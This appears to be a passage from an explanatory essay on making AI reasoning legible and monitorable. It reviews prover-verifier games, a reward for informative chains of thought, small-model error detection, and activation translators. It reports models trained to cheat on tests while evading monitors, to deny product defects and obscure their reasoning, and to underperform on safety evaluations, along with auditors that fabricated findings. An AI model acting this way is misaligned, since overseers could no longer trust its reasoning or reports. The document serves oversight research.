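Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. Human reviewers also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the game used no human judgments. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and much more often correct. But the prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people also got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions.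 The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different instructions, so the game also trains that network to write convincing wrong solutions.

The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak prover that was hard to follow. The researchers couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work. If so, the same may eventually be true of people, whose abilities stay roughly fixed while models improve.

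Developers may be able to avoid the legibility tax by using two models. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) first trains a solver only for correctness, then trains a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. The solver's own reasoning doesn't have to be legible, but the reader sees the translator's argument, which need not resemble the reasoning that produced the answer.

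### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

A method that trains the chain of thought without any checker comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They reward a model when its reasoning carries information about its own output. The model responds to the same prompt several times, and the algorithm compares how likely an output is after its own chain with how likely it is on average after all the chains:

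reward = log[p(output after its own chain) ÷ average p(output after each chain)] ÷ output length

Suppose a model tries the baker's problem four times and one attempt ends in "9". If that attempt's chain gives "9" a probability of 0.9 and the other three give it 0.1 each, the average is 0.3. The attempt's probability is three times the average, so the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If all four chains give "9" a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0, because any chain would have led to the same answer.

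Training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought. A second term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain. This discourages the model from starting to use "kelp" for 84, because it would have to respond to "kelp" differently than it did before.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made worse. One was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to be brief. Brevity training had lowered its score on graduate-level science from 3.79 to 3.48, averaged across Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 scales for legibility and coverage. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broad knowledge test and only 24% on competition mathematics. The abstract's claim that the method recovered "most or all" of the lost monitorability overstates the results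 for this model.

The other two models had learned to hide misconduct. A small Qwen model cheated on coding tests while training rewarded it for evading a monitor. A second copy of GPT-OSS-120B learned from invented documents about monitoring to deny product defects to customers and obscure its reasoning. For these models, the results were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coding attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
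| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Defective products the model denied were faulty | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying these rates shows that undetected cheating fell from about 85% of coding attempts to 17%, and undetected denials from about 34% of cases to under 2%. Most of the improvement in coding came from the model cheating less, while in customer support more of it came from the monitor catching denials the model still made. The penalty for changing what a chain leads to also seems to matter. Without it, the monitor caught more of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20% of the coding attempts that involved no cheating, compared with 4% with the penalty.

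The method also helped with undamaged models. On one set of harmful requests, a monitor's accuracy at predicting whether a small model would respond safely rose from 61% to 70%, averaged over safe and unsafe responses. A probe that read the model's activations improved from 71% to 80% accuracy, so training aimed at the text apparently made the activations easier to read too.

The evidence that answers depended more on the text was weaker. In the original GPT-OSS-120B, the share of chains with at least one step that clearly changed the answer's probability rose from 42% to 46%, a difference within the margin of error. The average chain also grew from 71 sentences to 115.

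### Why this differs from a penalty

A model that loses points for writing about a plan to cheat can avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning the plan. The new reward doesn't encourage this in the same way, because reasoning that leaves out the plan usually makes the cheating harder to predict. The training also doesn't use a monitor that the model could learn to fool. Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its reasoning once they accounted for length.

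A model's chain of thought may become misleading even if developers never grade it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that rewarding safe-looking outputs can also make the reasoning look safer than it is. The model may generalize from producing safe-looking outputs to producing safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. A repair stage could therefore be useful even when the reasoning was never graded.

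The new reward also has loopholes. A model can make its reasoning informative by copying the answer into it, as it would in a post-hoc explanation. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues didn't see their models do this, perhaps because the models didn't yet have an output when they began to reason. Copying might be easier for a more capable model that often has the answer in advance.

The method is also poorly suited to finding hidden motives. The agent that secretly favours one supplier could leave that preference out of its notes and still earn a high reward, because its notes on prices and delivery times predict its recommendation very well. The theory behind the method covers only properties that someone could judge from the prompt and the output, such as whether a program cheats, and an agent's reason for preferring a supplier can't be judged that way.

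Nor has anyone tested the method on misconduct that arose naturally in a leading model, or checked whether further training would undo the gains.

### What a small model can catch

Roytburg and colleagues, who found that the strongest solvers are not reliably the easiest for weaker models to learn from, also tested whether small models could find errors that someone had planted. A larger model slipped a wrong answer into a correct mathematical solution and carried it through to the end, without any hint of doubt. Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, then judged whether each solution was right. Its F1 scores for three of the most accurate solvers were:

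| Solver | Planted errors | The solver's own errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.83 | 0.47 |

The solvers' own errors came from problems that most of the models got wrong, so they were probably harder to spot. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why the score fell so much further for GPT-OSS than for R1. A monitor that does well on planted errors may therefore miss many of the mistakes a model makes on its own. On law-school logic puzzles with planted errors, the small model raised fewer false alarms when the solver's reasoning was more helpful, but it didn't catch more of the errors.

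*Monitoring Monitorability* found that stronger monitors generally do better. But when Roytburg and colleagues used a reader with 7 billion parameters to measure how much the reasoning helped, the solvers ranked in nearly the same order. Some models' reasoning seems more useful to small readers in general.

Current training may do little to encourage reasoning that weaker models can use. The researchers scored the same reasoning with two reward models, which developers use to grade responses during training. On problems that every solver answered correctly, the scores were almost unrelated to how much the reasoning helped weaker models.

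### Can one model translate another's activations?

A better reader of text can't recover reasoning that a model does internally and never writes down. Sparse autoencoders can list active features, but people still have to work out how those features fit together. A translator would go further. It would be a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words or answers questions about them.

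A fluent description could easily be a guess. Suppose a translator reads activations from the baker's problem and reports that the model is subtracting 39 from 84. Almost anyone would expect that step, so the translator might have inferred it from the topic. Researchers could test this by changing the activations so that the model works with 94 instead of 84, then checking whether the description changes too. This test is possible because they know what the model should be doing, which they wouldn't know for a long stretch of latent reasoning about an unfamiliar problem.

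Even a fairly accurate translator could mislead people about rare events. Suppose it detects 90% of hidden preferences but also reports a hidden preference in 5% of the decisions that don't involve one. If one decision in 1,000 involves a hidden preference, the translator will raise about 55 false alarms for every real case it finds. People would need another way to check each alarm.

A model might be the best translator of its own reasoning. Anwar and colleagues prove that a monitor that uses the model's own network to predict outputs can't misread what the model's reasoning will lead to, even if that reasoning is in a private code. But the monitor can still misjudge whether the output is harmful, and people should trust a model's explanation least when the model has a reason to hide something.

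Training a separate AI investigator can also go wrong. Rosu and Wang (2026, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*) trained small Claude models to question other models and uncover behaviour planted in those models' instructions. With the first two rewards, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they hadn't established. The researchers then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and used harmless targets in half of the training. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely accused harmless models. It relied on conversation, but a translator trained to produce interesting descriptions of activations could also learn to invent or overstate findings.

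One way to reduce the need for trust is to have the AI propose tests that people can run. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train an assistant that does this. If asked when a model deliberately underperforms, the assistant would write a short program that gives the model the same tasks with and without a label marking them as a safety evaluation. An AI judge would rate the skill shown in each answer from 0 to 10. The assistant would then suggest a kind of task on which it expects the label to lower the average rating by more than 1.5 points, and a person could run the program to check the prediction.

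The person would no longer have to trust the assistant's account of the result, but would still have to decide whether the program measures the right thing. If the model detected that the unlabelled tasks were also a test, it could underperform on both sets, and the difference between them would disappear. The program also relies on AI systems to write the tasks and judge the answers.

### Checking a proof without knowing how a model found it

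In mathematics, people can sometimes be certain that a model is right without knowing how it found the answer. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was that if a map made of polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse it. The determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) reverses it.

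A polynomial map disproves the Jacobian conjecture if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant but it sends two different points to the same place. Anyone who knows enough algebra can check both properties. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Verifying it doesn't explain how the model arrived at those particular polynomials.

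Most proofs take much longer to check, but computers can help. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the solutions to hard problems. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows. Lean can confirm a proof that no person understands, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. Experts could understand at least part of this proof. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said it introduces a completely new construction.

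Kirchner and colleagues similarly define legibility as whether a reader can verify a solution, regardless of how the prover reached it. That is enough for a theorem, whose truth doesn't depend on why a model looked for a proof, but not when an agent recommends a supplier, because the agent's motive matters and no program can confirm that the recommendation is the best one.

It is also unclear how much people can verify unaided once models surpass experts. The reviewers in the prover-verifier experiment were limited by time rather than ability, since most adults could solve grade-school problems in a few minutes. A harder test would give specialists several days to check solutions to problems they can't solve themselves, with errors in some of the solutions. Half of the specialists could have an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong. This would measure how many errors people catch alone, how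 much the assistant helps, and how often people follow it when it is wrong.
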